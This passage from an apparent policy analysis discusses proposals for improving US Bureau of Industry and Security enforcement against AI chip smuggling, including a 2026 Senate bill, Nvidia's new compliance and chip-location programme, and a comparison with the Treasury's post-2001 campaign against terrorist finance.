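In June 2026, Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, which deals with expertise rather than secret information. The bill would create technical advisory committees on chips, AI, robotics and other controlled goods, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). Members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve for up to three years.

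Outside engineers could help BIS spot implausible orders, such as one for chips that would not work with the rest of a buyer's equipment. They could also explain which controls a smuggler could get around with a small design change. Many of the best-qualified engineers will work for companies that BIS regulates, so the bureau would have to keep them away from competitors' applications and decisions that affect their employers.

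The bill would also increase BIS's funding and require Commerce to report to Congress within 120 days on a 2025 rule against AI chip smuggling. That report could be more useful for enforcement than the committees if it showed how often the rule had stopped suspicious sales. The bill would not give BIS any intelligence staff, and it has not become law.

### Nvidia's compliance programme

Nvidia announced its own changes on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to begin testifying to Congress, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026). Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. By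 comparison, Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000.

The requirement would help Nvidia establish where its customers' chips are, which it has struggled to do. It needs no new law, and Nvidia can start before Commerce writes any rules under the Chip Security Act. But it would not have covered the American companies in the Gatekeeper, Florida, ALX or Lui cases, because none of them was a foreign neocloud. Customers also check their own chips, so Nvidia will need to investigate when one stops reporting or leaves some chips out.

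Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and has created a post of vice president for global intelligence. The vice president's team will include former government officials and will deal with the intelligence agencies. With these hires, Nvidia could have someone who knows how to use Chung's declassified warnings. The hires could also create the conflict that the espionage rules are meant to prevent, if a former intelligence officer learns something about a competitor. The agencies would need to give Nvidia the same information they give other sellers and keep a record of what they share.

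Nvidia has a financial reason to limit what the team finds, since each suspicious customer may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its board set up a committee in November to oversee export controls, but directors answer to shareholders. At the hearing on 3 December, Scott asked whether chip companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The programme will be more credible if Nvidia has to let BIS compare its reports with the chips on site.

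### When the government already knew

Most of these proposals would help BIS learn about smuggling sooner. They would help less when officials had the information but did not act on it, or when one office had it and another did not.

| Case | What was slow | Proposal most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | BIS listed it 17 months after visiting its premises | None clearly; the delay came after BIS had strong grounds for suspicion |
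| Singapore's request for Super Micro records | Singapore was still waiting for most of the help 16 months later | Closer sharing with allies, if the Justice Department agreed to release the records |
| BIS checks related to Russia | Staff opened no lead after some failed checks | A permanent cell that follows up results |
| Reports on risky buyers | Officials in other departments did not know the reports existed | Detailees could pass them on, but direct access would be cheaper |

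In the Megaspeed case, ten detailees might have strengthened the argument of the departments that wanted a listing, but they could not have voted or controlled when Commerce circulated a proposal. If Commerce was waiting for prosecutors or protecting trade talks, another intelligence report would not have removed either reason for delay.

Congress could address this delay more directly by limiting how long the chair of the End-User Review Committee may hold a proposal before circulating it. It could also require Commerce to explain any longer delay to lawmakers in a classified report. Prosecutors could still ask for more time, and the President could still put diplomacy first, but someone would have to make and sign the decision to delay.

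The more precise listings Chung hopes for could ease the conflict between Commerce's two jobs when the target is a front company whose loss would cost American sellers little. But Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, and it would have been just as valuable a customer if the intelligence had been more precise.

### What the Treasury did after 2001

Chung takes the Treasury's campaign against terrorist finance as his model. Within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush gave the department wider powers to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists and their supporters. The Treasury also began using subpoenas to get payment records from SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries messages between banks.

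The Treasury's experience suggests that a regulator is more effective when it has its own intelligence staff. BIS could become more effective in a similar way by bringing in detailees or creating an intelligence office.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the information available. SWIFT held records of a large share of the world's international payments. Nvidia has good records of each chip's first sale, but nobody has a comparable record of every later sale or movement. Electronic location checks could supply part of that record, which may make them a closer equivalent to the Treasury's SWIFT programme than the ten detailees.

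The Treasury also had more help abroad, because in September 2001 the United Nations Security Council required every member state to freeze terrorists' funds. No such resolution covers AI chips. The Treasury's goal was also simpler. It wanted to block all terrorist financing, whereas the US government wants to sell some chips to China while stopping others.

The Treasury's speed also led to mistakes. In November 2001 it froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer network that many families relied on. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later reported that the FBI could not substantiate the allegation that al-Barakaat funded terrorists. The government took several people and businesses off its list. If BIS starts listing companies faster on secret evidence, it will need a quicker way to correct its errors.
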